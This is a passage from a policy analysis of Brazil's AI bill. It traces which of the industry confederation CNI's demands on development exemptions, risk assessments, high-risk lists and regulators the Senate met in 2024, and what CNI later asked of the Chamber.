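Valente and Martins also suggested that business had influenced the government. They wrote that the government had quietly supported the bill until late November, then began pushing to weaken it when the economic ministries and the ministry of industry joined the talks. They said these ministries were "possibly" following business groups, but cited no document or meeting. The transcript of 5 December shows only that the executive was involved in the negotiations. Senator Chico Rodrigues thanked a member of the government's team for suggesting changes and said that President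 Lula's government needed to get the bill approved.

Valente and Martins dated the government's change of position to the last days of November, more than four months after Viana called off the July vote. If they are right, pressure through the ministries could have affected the wording of the text that Gomes read out on 28 November, but it could not have caused the long delay before it.

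## What changed in the text, and what CNI still wanted

Between June and December 2024, CNI won looser rules on product development and risk assessment, but the Senate still passed a bill that covers all AI systems and lets regulators add to the high-risk list. The comparison starts from the substitute that Gomes filed in June. He went through his later changes with the committee on 28 November (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024) and again on 5 December (Senado Federal, *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial*, 2024).

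Most of CNI's gains came after the committee called off its July vote. The official file from Senado Federal lists 21 amendments that Gomes had accepted in full by 4 July and five more that he had accepted by 28 November. All five later amendments reduced companies' obligations. Four removed the requirement that companies with high-risk systems appoint a governance officer, and the fifth removed one of the grounds for classing a system as high-risk.

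Others outside business also wanted a lighter text. Gomes's report, in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 18ª Reunião* (2024), noted that the federal audit court had warned against excessive or premature regulation. The lawyers' institute IAB called the July revision extremely complex in its *Parecer Inteligência Artificial*.

| CNI's demand | June 2024 substitute | Text passed in December | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
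| Apply the law only from market entry | Exempts development and testing only if the purpose is purely scientific | Exempts research, development and testing before launch, except tests in real conditions | Partly met |
| Preliminary assessment only when the risk is in doubt | Compulsory for developers and deployers, with records kept for five years | Voluntary good practice, but compulsory for generative AI | Met for most systems |
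| Leave out everything that is not high-risk | Basic duties for all systems | Basic duties for all systems | Refused |
| Closed list of high-risk uses | Regulators can add uses | Regulators can add uses but must justify them | Refused |
| Flexible duties for high-risk systems | Impact assessment with detailed requirements; governance officer | Impact assessment with fewer requirements; no governance officer | Partly met |
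| Sectoral regulators in charge | They regulate their own sectors, under general rules from a central authority | Same division, with the ANPD named as coordinator and its residual role spelled out | Partly met |
| Easier rules for innovation | Simplified rules for open formats and nationally supported projects | Simplified rules also for public-interest projects and those serving science or industrial policy | Partly met |

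These results are hard to reconcile with the July claim that the committee had met nine of CNI's ten points, because Gomes made the two largest concessions, on development and preliminary assessments, only in November. CNI may have counted some points as met because the June text already covered them. For example, that text let companies write codes of practice for sectoral regulators to approve, which is close to the supervised self-regulation CNI wanted.

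### Development and testing

Article 1 of the June substitute exempted development and testing only while their purpose was exclusively scientific. A company building a product to sell would probably not have qualified. The November version dropped that condition and exempted the work until the system reached the market or entered service.

The bill still covered tests in real conditions. A company could design a robot that reacts to nervous workers, like the one Jefferson Gomes described, without following the bill's rules, but the rules would probably apply once it tested the robot among workers on a factory floor. This partly answers the objection that people can be harmed before a product goes on sale.

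This change has the clearest documentary link to CNI. The rapporteur named CNI when he discussed these rules in July, and Christina Aires was one of the witnesses who argued for the exemption in September. But on 28 November the rapporteur credited amendments by Marcos Rogério and Laércio Oliveira. On 5 December he refused to widen the exemption further, saying it was already broad.

### Preliminary and impact assessments

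Article 12 of the June text made the preliminary assessment compulsory, but sectoral regulators could simplify or waive it. In November, Gomes made it a good practice that the law would encourage. He said this would promote active risk management instead of mere compliance.

The change went further than Aires had asked. She had accepted an assessment when the risk was in doubt, but the new rule let companies decide whether to do one even then, except for generative AI. Gomes attributed the change to an amendment that Senator Mara Gabrilli filed on 4 November. No document connects the amendment to CNI, though Aires had made a similar argument two months earlier.

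Making the preliminary assessment voluntary could also weaken the algorithmic impact assessment. Under the June text, a company had to carry out the impact assessment if its preliminary assessment found a high risk. A company that skips the preliminary assessment may never recognise that its system is high-risk, and whether it carries out the impact assessment would then depend largely on a regulator noticing.

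The impact assessment also became lighter. The June version required companies to update it throughout the system's life, publish its conclusions and, where possible, involve the groups affected. If a system could cause irreversible harm, companies had to consider even incomplete or speculative evidence. On 5 December Gomes said he had partly accepted ten amendments, from six senators, to remove "excessive" requirements, but he did not tell the committee which ones he had removed.

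He said he was correcting the record, because he had made the changes earlier without crediting the amendments. The cuts therefore do not seem to have been part of the December deal between the government and the opposition. One of the ten amendments came from Izalci Lucas, who had brought CNI's report to the July meeting, but there is no evidence that CNI suggested it. Gomes rejected four more amendments on assessments, saying he had already loosened the rules considerably to encourage economic freedom.

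### Which systems count as high-risk

The June substitute listed 13 high-risk uses and let the SIA add others that met at least one of 12 criteria. One criterion was large-scale use, so regulators could in principle have listed a system simply because it affected many people. Gomes removed this criterion at Izalci's request. He said that most AI systems are trained on large amounts of data, which was an odd explanation because the criterion concerned the number of people affected, the area covered, and how long and how often people used the system.

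The power to add new uses, which CNI wanted deleted, stayed in both the November and December texts. Carlos Viana had also proposed deleting a similar power from Pacheco's original bill, but Gomes rejected his amendment in June on the grounds that technology changes faster than Congress can legislate.

In December Gomes added an argument aimed at industry. He said a closed list would give companies whose risky uses were missing from it an unfair advantage over competitors whose uses were listed, and that this could hurt Brazilian industry itself. He made one concession, based on an amendment by Senator Mecias de Jesus: regulators would have to give reasons for adding a use and answer for the decision. The June text already required public participation and a regulatory impact study before any addition.

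Gomes also refused to confine the law to high-risk systems. He told the committee on 28 November that high-risk systems were the law's focus, but that every system needed a minimum set of rights and duties. In practice, CNI got close to what it wanted for the camera that inspects welds. The camera's developer and the factory no longer have to carry out a preliminary assessment, and the basic duties in the June text mostly concerned transparency towards people, bias and information security. The company still has to know about those duties, and regulators can still reclassify the camera.

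The June version would have let anyone affected by a system with "relevant legal effects" demand an explanation or human review, even if the system was not high-risk. The passed version gives these rights only to people affected by high-risk systems. Gomes linked his changes in the article on these rights to amendments by Marcos Pontes, Marcos Rogério and Oliveira, and did not mention CNI.

### Regulators and innovation projects

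The June substitute left the choice of central authority to the government. The November version named the ANPD, although Gomes said it would need more investment and perhaps a new structure. In December he rewrote article 47 to state that the ANPD would act only where an economic activity had no regulator of its own.

The June text already gave the central authority full powers only over activities without a sectoral regulator, so the December rewrite is less of a victory for CNI than it sounds. Gomes listed the rewrite, which came from amendments by Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus, among his formal changes. The June text also went beyond coordination by letting the central authority issue general rules that sectoral regulators had to follow, on subjects such as impact assessments and certification.

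Gomes rejected Oliveira's proposal to give employers' confederations seats in the SIA. He said the system was meant to coordinate public bodies and did not represent economic sectors.

Between June and November, the simplified rules for innovation expanded to cover public-interest projects and projects that served the government's industrial, scientific or technological policies. Many of the projects Aires had sought easier rules for could fit this description. Gomes did not say who had proposed the new wording. The government also had reason to want it, since it would help projects under its own policies.

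### The worker article

Critics said that article 58 of the November version had lost its rules on mass dismissals and human review. The equivalent article in the June version, article 55, required the council for cooperation among regulators to work with the labour ministry on guidelines to reduce harm such as job losses, improve health and safety at work, and support collective bargaining. It had no rule on mass dismissals, so any such rule must have been added after June.

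It also had no separate rule on human review. But the June text gave the right to human review to anyone affected by a high-risk system, and its high-risk list included systems used to hire, dismiss or monitor workers. The December text kept this general right. Senator Humberto Costa, of the Workers' Party, still wanted an explicit guarantee for workers. He told the committee that app workers were already being removed without knowing why.

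Gomes rejected three amendments from Costa, Rogério Carvalho and Marcos Rogério on the worker guidelines. He said the text offered minimum guarantees and that the executive branch should develop the policy further. Data Privacy Brasil thought the November version had already weakened the constitution's promise to protect workers from automation.

In November the guidelines gained a reference to continuous training, an addition closer to CNI's views. Aires had called such training the best protection for workers. Gomes credited amendments by Fabiano Contarato, Izalci and Mecias de Jesus, but on 5 December he kept only Contarato's on the accepted list. Izalci had filed his on 9 July, the day he cited CNI's report in committee. The timing suggests a possible link between CNI and the training amendment, but no document shows CNI asking senators to remove a rule on dismissals.

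### Changes that other groups wanted

The last round of cuts, in the deal of 5 December, mainly concerned online speech. The June list of high-risk uses had included systems that recommend content on a large scale to keep people online for longer. Gomes removed internet applications from the list, saying the category was too vague and could affect freedom of expression. He also made three related changes:

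- Regulators could no longer classify a system as high-risk because it threatened the integrity of information, free expression, the democratic process or political pluralism.
- Article 31, which dealt with the same subjects in generative AI, disappeared.
- A new article 77 ruled out interpretations of the law that would restrict freedom of expression.

However, Gomes refused to delete a related passage from the duty to report serious incidents. Marcos Rogério, Mecias de Jesus and Izalci proposed the amendments that led to the cuts. Large platforms stood to gain from these amendments, but no document shows that CNI asked for them.

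The copyright rules, by contrast, became stricter for developers. The June substitute required companies to disclose the protected works they had used and let owners forbid the use, but it left payment to an experimental scheme run by a regulator. The version the Senate passed requires developers to pay. In December Gomes accepted one copyright amendment in full and seven in part, and rejected four. He said he wanted to balance the affected sectors without unduly restricting authors' rights. Marcos Rogério agreed that creators needed protection but would have preferred to put it in the copyright law.

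Gomes also rejected Viana's proposal for duty-free zones for data centres because untaxed imports could harm Brazilian equipment makers. That decision favoured manufacturers, but Gomes did not attribute it to CNI or anyone else.

### What CNI asked of the Chamber

CNI returned to many of these subjects in August 2025, in slides for the Chamber's special committee. In *Considerações Competitividade e Ecossistema*, Rodrigo Pastl Pontes (2025) listed eight objections to the bill on behalf of CNI's team. Eight months earlier, the rapporteur had thanked CNI for indicating that it agreed with the text. CNI had evidently accepted the Senate's version as a basis for further negotiation.

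Three of CNI's objections were about demands the Senate had refused or only partly met. It still wanted the bill to exclude low- and medium-risk systems and those that do not interact with people. It also found the high-risk definitions too vague and said the powers of the central authority and the sectoral regulators overlapped.

CNI also complained that the bill regulated AI from conception and development through to use. Its slides did not mention the exemption the Senate had added. CNI may have meant that the exemption was too narrow, or that companies would still have to document how they had built a high-risk system once they sold it. Because the slides did not explain the objection, they make the passed text sound closer to the June version than it was.

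In the slides, CNI also objected to principles borrowed from environmental law, such as precaution and prevention, and warned that the new user rights would lead to lawsuits. It argued that limits on training AI with copyrighted works could make Brazilian AI unviable and increase dependence on foreign technology. Copyright had played little part in its testimony to the Senate. Its remaining objection was to the burden on small companies and startups.

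CNI proposed regulating only high-risk and excessive-risk uses. Sectoral regulators would write the technical rules and carry out inspections, and their rules would prevail over general ones. The central authority would only coordinate. CNI also wanted fewer requirements such as algorithmic impact assessments, and a preference for systems developed in Brazil.

CNI also asked for lighter duties for off-the-shelf software and for AI built into products that other rules already cover, which would particularly help companies that buy their AI. In December the Senate had rejected amendments that would have kept a company's legal role from changing solely because it changed a system's purpose. The rapporteur rightly argued that a new purpose can change the risk even if the software stays the same. Without those amendments, a manufacturer that buys a general tool for stock control and then uses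 it to rank employees may take on new duties.

CNI's own examples illustrate his point. Pastl Pontes argued that many sectors use the same technologies, pairing driver-assistance systems in cars with automated vehicles in factories, and a system that detects drowsy drivers with a mining truck. But a drowsiness detector in a private car raises different questions from one that a mining company uses to monitor its drivers. The mining company's version might well have counted as high-risk under the June list, which covered systems that monitor workers' behaviour.

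The slides predicted higher costs, lost investment, an exodus of skilled people and a weaker industry if the bill stayed as it was. They gave no estimates of these effects, so deputies could not use the slides to judge whether, for instance, dropping impact assessments would save enough money to justify the loss of protection.

### The bill in the Chamber

Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the rapporteur in the Chamber's special committee, can recommend these changes in a new substitute. The Chamber did not vote on the bill in 2025. FIEMG (2025) based its guide for companies on the text the Senate had passed and warned them that the text could still change.

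In 2026 the Chamber postponed its vote while Hugo Motta sought an agreement with the Senate, and it was still discussing the bill in October. The delay gives CNI more time to persuade Ribeiro, but Motta's wish for an agreement makes it harder to bypass the Senate. Senators will have the final say on any amendments, and in 2024 they rejected both a closed high-risk list and a law limited to high-risk systems. CNI may also be able to influence the regulators' powers through the government's separate bill to create the SIA, which is before Congress too.
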